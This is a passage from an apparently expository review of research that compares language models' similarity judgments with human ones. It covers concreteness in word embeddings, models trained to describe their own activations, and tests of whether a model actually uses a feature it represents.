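The researchers compared these similarities with word embeddings from five systems, including BERT and GPT-2. They used regression to predict each word's embedding from its concreteness, then subtracted the prediction to remove any linear information about concreteness. The correlation with people's similarities fell by 20.6 percent on average. The largest drop, for word2vec, was 26 percent, which would take its correlation from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word length, word frequency or spelling never reduced a correlation by more than 7.6 percent.

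Iaia and colleagues conclude that concreteness drives the agreement between people and models. It was the most important feature they tested, but about four fifths of the correlation remained without it. They also chose nouns that were close in meaning and varied in concreteness, which made concreteness unusually likely to matter. It would explain very little in a set of animals and tools, where everything is concrete.

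The study used embeddings taken before BERT and GPT-2 process any context, so it doesn't show that a current model's similarity ratings depend on concreteness. It does suggest that concreteness could be added to a verified feature matrix with little extra work. An experimenter can ask the model how concrete each item is, even if the model never listed concreteness as a feature, and check whether this improves predictions of the similarity ratings.

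### Training models to describe their activations

If researchers can find features inside a model, they can also train the model to describe them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with three tasks in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.

In the first task, the model had to describe what a direction in its activations responds to. If a direction is active for Tokyo, New York and Paris, a good description is "city names". The researchers inserted the direction into the question as if it were a word and trained the model on descriptions from an existing collection.

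In the second task, the researchers ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The model had to predict whether its answer would change, and to what. In the third task, the researchers gave the model a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", and it had to predict what it would answer without the hint.

The researchers also trained other models to do the same tasks. For the first task, they tested how well each one described the activations of Llama-3.1-8B:

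| Source of the description | Features not used in training | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| The description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The first column shows a language model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how close each description was to the reference description. The second column shows how well the description predicts when the direction will be active, with 100 as a perfect correlation.

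Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than the larger Llama or Qwen did, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But its predecessor described those features just as well. Li and colleagues attribute the results to the similarity between the two models' activations, so the access is less private than "privileged" suggests. Song and colleagues addressed the same problem by comparing each model with near-identical ones.

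The advantage was larger in the other two tasks, for which the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict Qwen's behaviour. Qwen's predictions were exactly right 64.0 percent of the time for the changed activations and 83.4 percent for the hints, compared with 54.1 and 58.1 percent for Llama's. The comparison didn't include a model nearly identical to Qwen, so we can't tell how much of the gap such a model would have closed.

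Without training, Qwen's predictions were exactly right 5.0 percent of the time for activations and 8.9 percent for hints. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in 8.6 percent of cases, although the researchers had built the test so that it did so in about half. Asking a model about its internals without first training it for the task is therefore likely to produce poor answers.

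Li and colleagues trained a copy of each model to describe the original, which they kept fixed because training might change the activations the model was learning to describe. As a result, the copy reports on a model slightly different from itself. In a similarity experiment, the original would need to produce the ratings, and the trained copy would be used only to explain them.

The hint task would be easy to adapt. A model could learn to predict how its similarity rating for a sparrow and a bat would change if the question said that the bat couldn't fly. The experimenter could check each prediction by giving the original model the changed question.

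### Why a model may not use a feature it contains

Finding "can fly" in a model's activations for "bat" shows that the information is there, but the calculation that produces the rating may ignore it. Suppose, to simplify, that the rating depends on an activation h only through the sum u·h, where u is a list of weights. Adding an amount c of the flight direction v to h changes this sum by

u·(h + cv) − u·h = c(u·v)

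If u and v are perpendicular, u·v is zero, so changing how well the bat flies doesn't affect its rating. A researcher could still read flight from h perfectly.

The small models in *Cat, Rat, Meow* seem to contain information that they don't use in their answers. Qwen-2.5-0.5B's activations identified people's chosen word 80 percent of the time, but its answers matched that word only 44 percent of the time. Part of the gap could arise because the researchers recorded the activations for each word alone, and the model may represent a word differently when it appears in a question.

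Cosines have a related weakness, because they include every direction in the activations, whether or not it affects the answer. For example, two words could have a high cosine because both are common nouns, even if the model's rating depends on something else.

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens to the answer. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) describes a suitable task. The model decides which of two items is more like a third, either in size or in kind, and the researchers test methods of steering it towards judging by size or by kind. Large and small items occur about equally often in each kind, so a choice based on size will often differ from one based on kind.

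If strengthening the direction for size in a model's activations makes the model choose by size, that direction can affect its choices, but it may not have affected them before researchers strengthened it. Removing the direction is a better test of whether the model ordinarily uses it. If the choices stay the same, either they didn't depend on the direction or the model had the same information elsewhere.

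### Putting the three kinds of feature together

An experimenter could use one open model and one set of items to compare the model's self-described features, the dimensions that fit its choices and the features in its activations.

| | Source | Who supplies the name | Why it may not explain the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named feature | The model's description of one item | The model | The model may mention it only because texts do |
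| Derived dimension | Many choices among items | Usually people | It may only go together with what the model uses |
| Internal feature | Activations | People or a language model | The rating may not depend on it |

No known study has made this comparison. Suresh and colleagues had GPT-3's features and choices for the same 30 items, but the axes of their maps have no meaning of their own, so they can't be matched with individual features. Du and colleagues compared Llama's choices with its activations but didn't ask it to list features. Li and colleagues had models describe internal features but not judge similarity.

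An experimenter could reasonably start with the 128 objects that Studdiford and colleagues used, since 35,000 choices per model were enough to map them. The experimenter would also need a verified feature matrix and the activations for each object, and could then look for columns that match across the map, the feature matrix and the activations.

A feature that appears in the choices and activations but not in the lists would be one the model leaves out of its descriptions, as might happen with concreteness in a more abstract set of words. A feature in the lists and activations but not in the choices would be one the model represents but doesn't seem to use when comparing the objects. If "has feathers" appeared in all three, it would be a good candidate for a feature that affects the ratings. The experimenter could then remove it from the activations for "sparrow" and "penguin" to see whether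 the model still rated them as similar.
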